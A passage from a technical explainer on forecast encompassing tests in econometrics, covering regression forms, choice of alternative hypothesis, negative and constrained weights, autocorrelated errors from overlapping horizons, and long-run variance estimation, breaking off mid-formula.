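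In comparison B, form (a) gives λ = 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, so the analyst would not reject the null and might discard a forecast that is off only by a constant. Form (b) gives β2 = 1, β1 = 0 and a constant of −0.6, and fits every quarter exactly. Adding a constant to form (a) also gives λ = 1. Form (c) has a constant but still does not detect the new forecast's information, with a coefficient of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.14.

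Clements and Harvey derive the general conditions for such disagreements. The numerator of λ in form (a), once a constant is included, is

cov(e1, f2) − cov(e1, f1)

so λ can be positive because the new forecast predicts the benchmark's error, or because the benchmark's own forecast does. A benchmark that overreacts has errors that are negative when its forecast is high, which makes the second term add to λ. In comparison A the first term is zero and the whole λ comes from the second.

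They also calculated when this matters. In the cases they examined, when both forecasts came from fitted models that made the best use of their own predictors, a coefficient of zero in form (b) was also zero in the other two forms. The forms disagreed when the forecasts used their information inefficiently and the benchmark also left out a relevant variable. Then, in large samples, form (a) rejected true nulls too often and form (c) too seldom. Judgemental projections and surveys may well be inefficient in this way. In their simulations, which used probability forecasts, form (b) also usually had more power than the others when the forecasts came from fitted models, sometimes by a wide margin. With inefficient forecasts, form (c) had much less power than the other two, and neither (a) nor (b) was clearly better.

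For most comparisons with an official forecast, form (b) is therefore the better test of whether the new forecast contains extra information. Form (a) with a constant tests whether mixing some of the new forecast into the benchmark as published would reduce the benchmark's errors. Both are worth running. If only form (a) rejects the null, the analyst should correct the benchmark's scale and rerun the test before crediting the new forecast with extra information.

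### What counts as evidence against the null

The null for form (a) is that e1 (e1 − e2) averages zero, so a run of positive products is evidence for the new forecast. If e1 is 0.6 and e2 is −0.3, the product is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) points out that the product can be heavy-tailed, meaning prone to extreme values, if either forecast's errors are. A quarter in which e1 is 6 and e1 − e2 is 3 adds 18 to the sum, about as much as 33 quarters with a product of 0.54.

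The alternative hypothesis determines what a rejection means. The usual choice is the one-sided alternative λ > 0, which means the new forecast deserves some positive weight. The two-sided alternative, λ ≠ 0, also counts a negative weight as evidence against the null. With 40 forecasts and a 5% level, the estimate has to be about 1.7 standard errors above zero in the one-sided test, and about 2.0 standard errors away from zero in the two-sided test.

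The one-sided test's lower threshold makes useful forecasts easier to detect. In the running example, λ is 0.38, and its standard error is about 0.16 if the errors are independent over time. A one-sided test would then detect the new forecast's value in roughly three out of four such records, and a two-sided test in roughly two out of three.

Clements and Harvey describe the one-sided alternative as typical because it rules out a negative weight on the new forecast. Few institutions would want to publish a combination that gives a forecast negative weight. Pitarakis gives a stronger reason for the case where the new model is the benchmark plus extra predictors. If those predictors help, the best weight on the larger model is one, so a departure from the null can only be positive.

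In other cases λ can be negative, as in the running example with an error correlation of 0.95. The covariance is then 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, which is larger than the benchmark's variance of 1:

λ = (1.00 − 1.045) / (1.00 + 1.21 − 2.09) = −0.045 / 0.12 ≈ −0.38

The best combination gives the benchmark a weight of 1.38 and subtracts 0.38 of the new forecast. The two forecasts' errors are now highly correlated, but the new forecast's errors are larger, so moving from the benchmark toward the new forecast tends to move away from the outcome. The negative weight reduces the mean squared error by less than 2%. With 40 forecasts the standard error of λ would be about 0.46, larger in magnitude than the estimate. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights emerge when forecasters combine highly correlated forecasts with similar variances, and that the estimated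 weights then have large variances. They conclude that the common practice of setting negative weights to zero has its merits but isn't optimal.

Some negative weights do reflect information. Suppose that import prices and oil prices both directly affect inflation, but the benchmark uses only import prices and the new forecast uses only the exchange rate. Import prices are correlated with both oil prices and the exchange rate, which are unrelated to each other. Including the exchange rate in the regression removes its part of the variation in import prices, so what remains is a clearer measure of oil prices. If both correlations are 0.5, all three variables have the same variance, and oil and import prices have equal effects on inflation, form (b) gives the benchmark a weight of 1.11 and the new forecast a weight of −0.67. Clements and Harvey report that the benchmark fails to encompass the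 new forecast in this case, and say that this may seem surprising because the new forecast is unrelated to the omitted variable.

Fair and Shiller's negative weight on the DRI forecast is another such case. The weight was −1.25, 2.5 standard errors below zero, while the weight on the survey was 2.36. A one-sided test for a positive weight would not have rejected the hypothesis that the DRI forecast adds no information.

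Some economists define encompassing in form (b) more strictly, requiring α = 0, β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. The alternative is then broader, because it holds if any of these restrictions fails. An F test, which tests the three restrictions together, can reject because the benchmark is biased or badly scaled, as well as because the new forecast adds information. In comparison A the F statistic is 10.4 against a critical value of 5.4, although the new forecast is noise. The joint test is a good check on the benchmark, but a rejection doesn't show that the new forecast is useful.

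Analysts have to choose the alternative before they see the estimates. In Fair and Shiller's four-quarter-ahead regressions with Fair's model, the Wharton forecast got a weight of about a third, 1.75 standard errors above zero. They read this as not significant, which is correct for a two-sided test at the 5% level. With a one-sided test at that level, they would have concluded that the Wharton forecast added information.

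### Running the test in both directions

Rejecting λ = 0 does not show whether the benchmark is still needed. To test that, the analyst swaps the roles of the two forecasts. Form (a) needs no second regression, because the benchmark's weight is 1 − λ and the new forecast encompasses the benchmark if λ = 1. In the running example, the estimate of λ is 2.4 standard errors above zero and 3.9 below one, so both forecasts are needed. Form (b) covers both tests through β1 and β2. Form (c) requires a second regression, of e2 on f1, as The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains for students.

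With DRI as the benchmark, Fair and Shiller's results for real GNP include an example of every possible outcome. In the table, VAR stands for vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several series from their own and each other's past values.

| New forecast adds to the benchmark | Benchmark adds to the new forecast | Conclusion the data permit | Example against DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
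| Yes | Yes | Each has information that the other lacks, so combine them or merge the models | Fair's model, one quarter ahead |
| Yes | No | The new forecast is useful, with no clear sign that the benchmark adds to it | Fair's model, four quarters ahead |
| No | Yes | The benchmark is useful, with no clear sign that the new forecast adds to it | VAR, one quarter ahead |
| No | No | The record can't separate the forecasts | Wharton, one quarter ahead |

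DRI and Wharton were both informative, but their forecasts were too similar for the regression to separate. The last row is therefore easy to misread as showing that neither forecast was useful.

A "no" in the table means that the test did not reject, which is weaker than evidence of encompassing. In the running example, a one-sided test fails to detect a true weight of 0.38 in about a quarter of records of 40 forecasts and about half of records of 20. Suppose an analyst with 40 forecasts estimates λ at 0.20 with a standard error of 0.16. The test does not reject, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of weights that a two-sided test would not reject, runs from about −0.12 to 0.52, which includes both zero and 0.38.

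To argue that the benchmark encompasses the new forecast, the analyst needs an interval so narrow that every weight inside it would barely improve the forecast. The best combination lowers the mean squared error by λ² × var(e1 − e2), so in the running example a weight of 0.1 lowers it by less than 1%. If the estimate were exactly zero, the upper end of the interval would fall to 0.1 only with more than 400 forecasts, which is over a century of quarterly data. An analyst can therefore use macroeconomic records to show that a new forecast adds information, but almost never to show that it adds none. Publishing the estimate and its interval is more informative than publishing only the test's verdict.

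### Several new forecasts at once

Researchers often compare a benchmark with a whole set of machine-learning models. If they test ten useless forecasts one at a time at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 40%. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Tests for multiple forecast encompassing*, developed tests of whether one forecast encompasses all its competitors together. The regression extends form (a), with one term for each new forecast:

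e1 = λ2 (e1 − e2) + λ3 (e1 − e3) + … + λM (e1 − eM) + ε

The null hypothesis is that every λ is zero, and an F test checks this jointly. A rejection means that at least one of the new forecasts adds information to the benchmark, but it does not show which.

The individual coefficients can be misleading when the new forecasts resemble each other. The running example could include a second new forecast with the same root mean squared error of 1.1, the same correlation of 0.6 with the benchmark's errors, and a correlation of 0.9 with the errors of the first. Each new forecast then gets a weight of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.32, so neither looks useful. The joint F statistic is 3.1, just short of the critical value of 3.2. If the analyst tests the average of the two new forecasts instead, its weight is 0.41, 2.5 standard errors from zero. Averaging similar forecasts gives a more powerful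 test here, provided the analyst chooses the group without looking at the outcomes.

In *Forecast Combination Based on Multiple Encompassing Tests in a Macroeconomic DSGE System*, Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2010) run the multiple test using each forecast in turn as the benchmark. They drop the forecasts whose null the test rejects and average the rest equally. If it rejects every null or none, they average all the forecasts. They tried this on data simulated from a model of the euro-area economy, with four forecasting models and samples of 40 to 200 observations. For forecasts one step ahead, the rule hardly improved on a plain average of all four, but at horizons longer than two it was clearly better. A strict significance level, mainly 1%, worked best. Even at 10%, the test seldom excluded a poor forecast.

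### Weights that cannot be negative

Negative weights cause more trouble when there are many forecasts, because the regression can offset one similar forecast against another to fit past errors. Candelon and Roccazzella (2024), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, avoid this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. These constraints rule out extreme weights caused by estimation error and exclude noise forecasts that would only help to fit the past. An intercept allows for bias.

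The usual critical values don't apply to this estimate because the true weight under the null is zero, the lowest value the constraint allows. Under the null, the unconstrained estimate would be negative in about half of all samples, so the constrained estimate is exactly zero and there is no evidence against the null. When they test a single weight, Candelon and Roccazzella therefore halve the ordinary p-value from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which lowers the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 2.71.

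They compared this test with an unconstrained one in simulations with 10,000 repetitions, nine forecasts and a nominal level of 5%. The table gives their results for errors that are independent over time. The two columns on the right are size-adjusted, meaning that each test's threshold is set so that the test rejects true nulls exactly 5% of the time.

| Number of outcomes | False rejections, constrained | False rejections, unconstrained | Detection of a true weight of 0.2, constrained | Detection of a true weight of 0.2, unconstrained |
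|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8.1% | 12.2% | 52% | 45% |
| 56 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 83% | 81% |
| 112 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 99% | 99% |

The constraint helps most in short records, although with 28 outcomes the constrained test still rejects true null hypotheses too often. By 112 outcomes, the constraint makes little difference. The method also works with more forecasts than outcomes, where an ordinary regression has no unique solution. With 80 forecasts and 40 outcomes, it detected a weight of 0.2 in 34% of samples, compared with 24% for a version without the constraint.

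These simulations favour the constraint, since the true weights in them are never negative. On Fair and Shiller's survey and DRI forecasts, the constrained test would have set DRI's negative weight to zero and lost the correction it provided. The constraint is better suited to many similar machine-learning forecasts, where a negative weight is probably due to sampling error, than to a pair of forecasts with different publication dates.

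### Probability forecasts

When a forecast is a probability, such as a 30% chance of recession within a year, the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error is then called the Brier score, and forms (a) to (c) apply without change. Clements and Harvey also consider the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the predicted probability. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a recession arrives, a forecaster who gave it 1% instead of 10% has a squared error of 0.98 instead of 0.81, but a logarithmic score of 4.6 instead of 2.3. Their calculations show that when the true weights are known, the two scores give the same answer about whether one forecast encompasses another. In a finite sample, a test based on one score can reject when a test based on the other does not.

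Form (b) can produce combined "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, avoid this with a probit regression, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1:

P(y = 1) = Φ(α + β1 L(f1) + β2 L(f2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and L(f) = ln(f / (1 − f)) is the log-odds of a forecast f. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

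The new forecast comes from a logistic regression on 122 monthly US series, each converted into a yes-or-no signal of whether the series is unusually weak. The benchmarks use the same series in their original continuous form. They include a logistic regression and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. The out-of-sample forecasts start in 1990 and cover horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months.

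For forecasts three months ahead, the coefficient on the new forecast was 0.59 (p < 0.001) and the coefficient on XGBoost was 0.03 (p = 0.69). A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient is zero. In all nine comparisons, the coefficient on the new forecast was significant at the 1% level and the coefficient on the benchmark was not significant at the 5% level. Billakanti and Shin take these results as strong evidence for their method, and the results do show that the new forecast adds information.

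The case that it encompasses the benchmarks is weaker. Twelve months ahead, the XGBoost benchmark had a coefficient of 0.077 with a two-sided p-value of 0.069. Against the usual one-sided alternative, the p-value is about 0.035, so XGBoost would count as adding information. In another comparison at that horizon, where both models first condensed their inputs into a few common factors, the benchmark's coefficient was 0.31 with a p-value of 0.24. The implied 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the benchmark could still have a substantial weight. The 420-month sample is also less informative than its length suggests, because its 36 recession months come from only four recessions.

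## How autocorrelated forecast errors distort the test

The standard error of 0.16 in the running example assumes that each of the 40 forecasts is a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for forecasts one quarter ahead, but not for year-ahead forecasts made every quarter, because a single surprise in the economy affects several errors in a row. The errors are then autocorrelated, meaning that each is correlated with earlier ones, and the ordinary standard error is usually too small.

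### Why the errors overlap

Suppose a forecaster knows prices through the last quarter of 2024 and predicts the rise in prices over the four quarters of 2025. If quarterly price changes are unpredictable apart from their average, the forecast error is the sum of four quarterly surprises, u1 + u2 + u3 + u4. Three months later, the forecaster knows u1 and predicts the rise over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. The new error is u2 + u3 + u4 + u5, which shares three of its four surprises with the first.

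If every surprise has the same variance s, each error has a variance of 4s and neighbouring errors have a covariance of 3s, so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation is 0.50 for errors two quarters apart and 0.25 for errors three quarters apart. Errors four quarters apart have no surprises in common, so they are uncorrelated. For a forecast h steps ahead, the correlation at lag j (between errors j quarters apart) is 1 − j/h up to lag h − 1, and zero after that.

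Even optimal forecasts can have autocorrelated errors. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, use the standard result that errors from optimal h-step forecasts are correlated up to lag h − 1 at most. Any older error was already known when the forecast was made, so an optimal forecast would have used whatever information it contained. Each error is a weighted sum of the surprises that arrive over the h periods after the forecast is made. The weights need not be equal, but equal weights are a good approximation for inflation. One of the paper's simulations takes its weights from errors in US inflation forecasts. For h = 4 the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which imply correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.24 at lags 1, 2 and 3.

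The rule measures h from the last known outcome. The Bank of England starts counting one quarter later, so its forecast errors at h = 4 can include five quarters of surprises and be correlated up to lag 4. This is consistent with Abiry and colleagues, who allow for correlation up to lag h in the standard errors of their bias and efficiency tests.

Economists met this problem early in research on exchange rates. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) traces the point to a 1980 article by Hansen and Hodrick. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), used weekly data on forward rates up to 90 days ahead to get the largest possible sample. At 90 days, each error overlaps with the next twelve.

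### What overlap does to the running example

Treat the 40 forecasts of the running example as year-ahead forecasts made every quarter. The estimated λ is 0.38. The ordinary standard error comes from the variance of the residual ε, which is 0.87, and the variance of the gap between the forecasts, which is 0.89:

√(0.87 / (40 × 0.89)) ≈ 0.156

The t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error, is about 2.4.

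The sampling error in λ comes from the products of gap and residual. If both are autocorrelated, neighbouring products tend to have the same sign, and their sum varies more than the ordinary formula allows. When the two series are otherwise unrelated, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

1 + 2 × [ρ1 r1 + ρ2 r2 + ρ3 r3 + …]

where ρj is the autocorrelation of the residual at lag j and rj is that of the gap. If both have autocorrelations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, the factor is 1 + 2 × (0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 2.75. The standard error rises to 0.26 and the t-ratio falls to about 1.5.

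In the table, the residual always has the autocorrelations that come from overlap, and only the persistence of the gap changes.

| Autocorrelation of the gap at lags 1, 2 and 3 | Variance factor | Standard error of λ | t-ratio | How often an uncorrected two-sided 5% test rejects a true null | Independent forecasts with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 5% | 40 |
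| 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 17% | 20 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 24% | 15 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 3.75 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 31% | 11 |

Overlap does not distort the test in the first row, because a gap that changes sign at random breaks up the runs in the residual. Few real gaps change sign at random. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024) shows that the Bank's inflation forecasts two and three years ahead have averaged close to the 2% target. The gap between these forecasts and those of a model that extrapolates recent inflation is therefore roughly inflation minus 2%, which keeps its sign for years.

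The usual one-sided test is also unreliable, rejecting a true null about 16% of the time in the third row. An analyst who knew the correct standard error would avoid these false rejections but would detect the true weight of 0.38 in only about 43% of records, compared with three-quarters if the errors were independent.

One remedy is to keep only one forecast a year, so that no two errors overlap. With 40 quarters, this leaves ten forecasts and a standard error of about 0.31, compared with 0.26 when all 40 are used. The forecasts in between therefore add some information, but far less than their number suggests. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, study the same problem in multi-period stock returns. They show that regressing overlapping returns on a predictor gives numerically the same slope as regressing single-period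 returns on a transformed predictor. They also warn that the usual corrections can give misleading confidence intervals. The next section discusses how to choose standard errors.

### Errors that persist longer than the overlap

Autocorrelation in real forecast errors often lasts longer than h − 1 quarters. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2025) compare two forecasts of euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One comes from a model that uses only past inflation, and the other is a naive forecast of 2% every quarter.

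| Lag in quarters | Overlap alone, h = 4 | Past-inflation model, h = 4 | Constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

If the residual and the gap in the running example both had the autocorrelations in the third column, the variance factor would be about 4.5, even without counting lags beyond the fourth. The 40 forecasts would then provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

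Partly because samples are short, an analyst can seldom tell from one macroeconomic record whether forecast errors remain autocorrelated beyond the forecast overlap. With 44 quarters and overlapping errors, an estimated autocorrelation at lag 4 has a standard error of about 0.25, so an estimate of 0.42 is less than two standard errors from zero.

Forecast errors can also be autocorrelated because the forecaster adjusts too slowly. Suppose the best forecast of next quarter's inflation is this quarter's inflation, but the forecaster moves the forecast only halfway there each quarter. Each error is then half the previous error plus a new surprise, so the errors have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at lags of one, two and three quarters, even though the forecast periods do not overlap. Abiry and colleagues found signs of slow adjustment in the Bank's unemployment forecasts, where earlier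 revisions predicted the final one. For inflation, they tested whether revisions were too small by regressing forecast errors on the latest revision, and found no significant relationship at any of twelve horizons. This is weak evidence either way, because the estimates are imprecise. Four quarters ahead, the coefficient was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with large underreaction or none.

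Structural breaks have a similar effect. If a variable's average changes but the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one, the errors have the same sign until somebody changes the model. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, over-predicted productivity growth for about a decade (Hendry and Muellbauer, *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, Economics Observatory). According to Abiry and colleagues, the Bank of England's forecasts of wage growth one and two years ahead were too high before the pandemic and too low after it, a bias that a constant in the regression cannot absorb because its sign changes.

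A careful forecaster can still make a run of errors of the same sign. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, points out that structural change can make a forecast look inefficient in hindsight even if it was rational when made. After two positive errors, the forecaster cannot know whether a third and fourth will follow.

A forecaster may also accept persistent errors on purpose. Coroneo gives the example of a policymaker who minds inflation above the projection more than inflation below it. This policymaker would want a forecast above the most accurate one, and further above it when inflation is hard to predict. If the margin is 0.2 points in calm years and 0.8 in turbulent ones, the errors average −0.2 and −0.8 respectively. Because calm and turbulent periods last for years, the errors are autocorrelated far beyond lag h − 1.

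### When the new forecast only corrects old errors

Autocorrelation in forecast errors beyond what overlapping horizons cause affects the interpretation of λ as well as its standard error. If the benchmark's known errors predict its next one, a new forecast can receive weight merely because it adjusts faster than the benchmark.

The UK inflation surge may be a case of this. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's errors, but argue that slow reactions also mattered. They show that a run of large and growing one-step-ahead errors with the same sign is enough to infer that the trend has broken, and that updating the forecasting model at that point gives substantial gains over the Bank's projections. In *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting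 UK inflation* (2025), they recommend quickly replacing intercept corrections, which add a constant to the forecast to offset recent errors, with a new trend. They published the method after the surge, so it still needs to be tested on a future break.

A machine-learning model re-estimated every quarter may do something similar without its owner intending it. The running example can represent an extreme case. Let eL be the latest benchmark error known at the forecast origin, with a variance of 1, and suppose that

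e1 = 0.58 eL + v

where v is a new surprise with a variance of 0.66. The new forecast adds the same correction to the benchmark, plus noise w with a variance of 0.55:

f2 = f1 + 0.58 eL + w

The root mean squared errors are again 1.0 for the benchmark and 1.1 for the new forecast, the error correlation is 0.6 and λ is 0.38. But the new forecast adds only information about the benchmark's own past errors. The benchmark's owner could do better without it. Adding 0.58 eL to the benchmark lowers the root mean squared error to 0.81, while combining the two forecasts lowers it only to 0.93.

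### The lagged-error check

To find out whether this is happening, the analyst adds the latest known error to the regression:

e1 = α + λ (e1 − e2) + γ eL + ε

In the example, γ is 0.58 and λ is zero. If λ had stayed near 0.38, the new forecast would have contained something that a simple error correction did not. Including eL reduces precision only slightly here, raising the standard error of λ from 0.16 to 0.17 before any allowance for overlap. The loss is larger when the gap closely follows eL, and it may then be impossible to separate the two explanations with the available record. Form (b), the regression of the outcome on both forecasts, can include eL in the same way.

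The main difficulty is choosing which past error to include in the regression. The error in the previous row of the dataset is not yet known when the forecast is made, because the outcome of a year-ahead forecast made last quarter is still three quarters away. That error contains surprises from after the forecast origin. Because the errors overlap, its coefficient would be about 0.75, and it would appear to explain more than half the variance of e1, even for an optimal forecast.

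On the Bank's count, a forecast for quarter t has its origin in quarter t − h, when the latest published outcome is for quarter t − h − 1. The benchmark's forecast of that outcome at the same horizon dates from quarter t − 2h − 1. So eL is the error from h + 1 rows earlier. If the outcome for the origin quarter is already known, as the textbook rule assumes, eL is the error from h rows earlier.

The year-ahead forecast of February 2023 targets the first quarter of 2024, but the latest known outcome is for the last quarter of 2022, so the relevant error is that of the November 2021 forecast. The analyst should calculate it from the data available in February 2023, because the forecaster did not know later revisions. The table does this for four of the Bank's inflation forecasts, using the figures in Abiry and colleagues.

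| Forecast origin | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error e1 | Latest known year-ahead error eL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2024 Q1 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 0.58 | 7.34 |
| May 2023 | 2024 Q2 | 3.38 | 2.04 | −1.34 | 4.98 |
| August 2023 | 2024 Q3 | 2.78 | 2.03 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| November 2023 | 2024 Q4 | 3.13 | 2.48 | −0.65 | −2.80 |

The last column shows a strong run of errors, but it would have been useless for correcting the forecasts. In February 2023, adding half of the latest known error would have raised the forecast to 6.7%, against an outcome of 3.6%. Inflation had already peaked by the time the year-ahead errors were known.

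Errors at shorter horizons are known sooner, which is one reason Castle and colleagues work with one-step-ahead errors. An analyst can use the latest one-quarter-ahead error as eL instead. In May 2022 the Bank's latest one-quarter-ahead error was 1.7 points, and its new year-ahead forecast was also too low by 1.7 points. Three months later the latest error was 2.1 points, but the new year-ahead forecast was too high by 2.8. Adding the latest error to each year-ahead forecast would have removed the May error but increased the August error to 4.9 points.

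These are a few quarters from one episode, so they provide little evidence about γ in general. Even in a long record, a large γ may come entirely from one break. The analyst should rerun the regression without the quarters around that break before concluding that the benchmark's owner ignores past errors.

### Regressions in trending levels

Persistence is most extreme when the target is a trending level, such as real GDP or the price index. Fair and Shiller worked with changes in real GNP because almost any forecast of a growing level follows the outcome closely.

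A false rejection can also occur when the benchmark's errors and the gap between the forecasts both trend. Suppose the errors move steadily from −2 to +2 over 40 quarters, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on top, and the gap also moves in a straight line for an unrelated reason. The t-ratio on the gap will typically be about 7 in absolute value, with a positive λ if the gap drifts upward and a negative λ if it drifts downward.

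Random walks, which wander without returning to an average, produce the same false relationship without a steady trend. If an analyst regresses one random walk on an unrelated one, using 40 observations and ordinary standard errors, the slope is significant at the 5% level more than half the time. Granger and Newbold called this problem spurious regression in 1974.

Forms (a) and (d) are less exposed because the trend shared by the outcome and both forecasts cancels out of errors, gaps and changes. Form (b) in levels leaves the trend in all three series, and form (c) leaves it in the new forecast, which is used to predict the benchmark's error. For a level target, the analyst should therefore convert forecasts and outcomes to growth rates before using form (b) or (c).

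Working with errors or changes does not fully remove the danger. The error of a constant 2% forecast is inflation minus 2, which is exactly as persistent as inflation. Coroneo and Iacone ran a unit-root test on the euro-area forecast errors, with the null hypothesis that a series behaves like a random walk. The test rejected the null for the past-inflation model only one quarter ahead, and did not reject it for the constant forecast. Coroneo and Iacone attribute the failures to reject partly to the test's low power, but still recommend running it as a warning before any comparison with a naive benchmark.

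Simulations of the equal-accuracy test show how badly autocorrelated errors can distort it. One benchmark's error contained a component that kept 95% of its value from each period to the next. With 50 forecasts, a nominal 5% test that allowed for only a little autocorrelation rejected a true null 56% of the time. With 100 forecasts, it still did so 49% of the time.

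## Choosing standard errors and critical values

Testing λ when forecast periods overlap requires an estimate of how much the overlap adds to the variance and a critical value that allows for the error in that estimate. With only 40 forecasts, an analyst who corrects the standard error but not the critical value will still reject too many true null hypotheses.

### The long-run variance

Under the null hypothesis, the product

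d = e1 (e1 − e2)

averages zero. Write d̄ for its average over the T forecasts. If the products were independent, the variance of d̄ would be γ0 / T, where γ0 is the variance of d. If they are autocorrelated, the covariance between every pair of products also counts. With γj for the covariance between products j quarters apart, the variance of d̄ is approximately LRV / T, where LRV is the long-run variance:

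LRV = γ0 + 2 (γ1 + γ2 + γ3 + …)

Each covariance counts twice because every pair of quarters appears in both orders.

In the running example, d̄ is 0.34 on average. For normally distributed errors, the variance of d is var(e1) × var(e1 − e2) + cov(e1, e1 − e2)², or 0.89 + 0.12 = 1.01. If the errors are independent over time, the standard error of d̄ is √(1.01 / 40) = 0.16, and d̄ is 2.1 standard errors above zero. The year-ahead overlap described earlier raises the long-run variance to 2.77 and the standard error to 0.26, so d̄ is 1.3 standard errors above zero.

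The analyst has to estimate all this from the record. Diebold and Mariano's original estimator uses the sample covariances

γ̂j = (1/T) Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−j} − d̄)

and adds them up to lag h − 1, giving each lag the same weight. The cut-off matches the overlap between forecasts, so on the Bank of England's count it is h.

### Negative variances

A true variance cannot be negative, but this estimate can. Suppose that eight forecasts made three quarters ahead give products of 1.3, 1.3, −0.7, −0.7, 1.3, 1.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The average is 0.3, and every product is 1 above or below it. The sample covariances are γ̂0 = 1, γ̂1 = 0.125 and γ̂2 = −0.75, so the estimate is

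1 + 2 × (0.125 − 0.75) = −0.25

An equally weighted sum of sample autocovariances can give a negative variance estimate, which has no real square root and therefore no standard error. The sum over all possible lags is exactly zero because deviations from a sample mean add up to zero. A sum that stops at an earlier lag can be positive or negative.

Harvey and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating 10,000 records for each combination of horizon and sample size. The table gives their results for the encompassing test when the null is true. In each range, the lower figure is for strongly autocorrelated errors and the higher one is for independent errors, whose covariances do less to keep the sum positive.

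| Horizon h | T = 8 | T = 16 | T = 32 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–7% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 18–28% | 5–13% | 1–3% | 0% |
| 6 | 36–42% | 13–22% | 2–9% | 0–2% |

The problem is therefore rare with 40 forecasts made one year ahead and common with few forecasts made at long horizons. In a simulation matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, the estimate was negative about 15% of the time for 25 forecasts made eight quarters ahead, and about a third of the time for 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead.

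Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. The test statistic is then infinite, and a one-sided test rejects the null whenever d̄ is positive. With eight six-step-ahead forecasts, a test at the 10% level rejected about 25% of true nulls. Never rejecting when the variance estimate is negative kept the rate below 14% in all the main simulations, but it made the test less likely to detect useful forecasts.

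### Bartlett weights

The usual way to guarantee a positive estimate is to give distant lags less weight. The Bartlett estimator, which economists also call Newey–West, multiplies the covariance at lag j by 1 − j/M, where M is the bandwidth, and ignores lags of M or more. In the example with eight forecasts, M = 3 gives lags 1 and 2 weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate becomes 0.67. Standard errors built from such estimates are called heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) because in large samples they allow for both changing variance and autocorrelation.

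In some programs, the user sets the bandwidth by entering the highest lag included, L. The weights are then 1 − j/(L + 1), so L = 3 is the same choice as M = 4.

Bartlett weights also shrink autocovariances that are truly nonzero. In the running example with year-ahead overlap, using M = 4 reduces the long-run variance from its true value of 2.77 to 2.14, which makes the standard error 12% too small before any sampling error. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues with 32 strongly autocorrelated forecasts at h = 4, a 10% encompassing test with Bartlett weights rejected 17% of true nulls. The test rejected 13% with the original estimator, which used Bartlett weights only when the variance estimate was negative, and the small-sample correction described next.

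### The encompassing statistic and its correction

The test statistic divides the average product by its standard error:

S = d̄ / √(LRV / T)

Estimates of the long-run variance tend to be too low in small samples, even with equal weights, because the analyst measures deviations from the sample's own average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold worked out the approximate size of this bias in 1997 and used the result for encompassing tests in 1998. Their correction multiplies S by

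√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

With T = 40 forecasts, the small-sample correction factor is 0.99 for a forecast horizon of h = 1, 0.91 for h = 4 and 0.71 for h = 12. The correction also takes critical values from the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, which raises the one-sided 5% value from 1.64 to 1.68 for T = 40.

S is closely related to the t-ratio on λ in form (a), the regression of e1 on (e1 − e2), because the estimated λ is d̄ divided by the average squared gap between the forecasts. The two tests differ in how they measure uncertainty. The ordinary t-ratio assumes that the size of the regression's residual is unrelated to the size of the gap. Macroeconomic errors often violate this assumption, because in a crisis both forecasts tend to miss badly and to disagree more than usual.

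This is why Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold preferred S when errors are heavy-tailed. If the two errors follow a joint t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the true variance of the ordinary t-ratio under the null is

(ν − 2) / (ν − 4)

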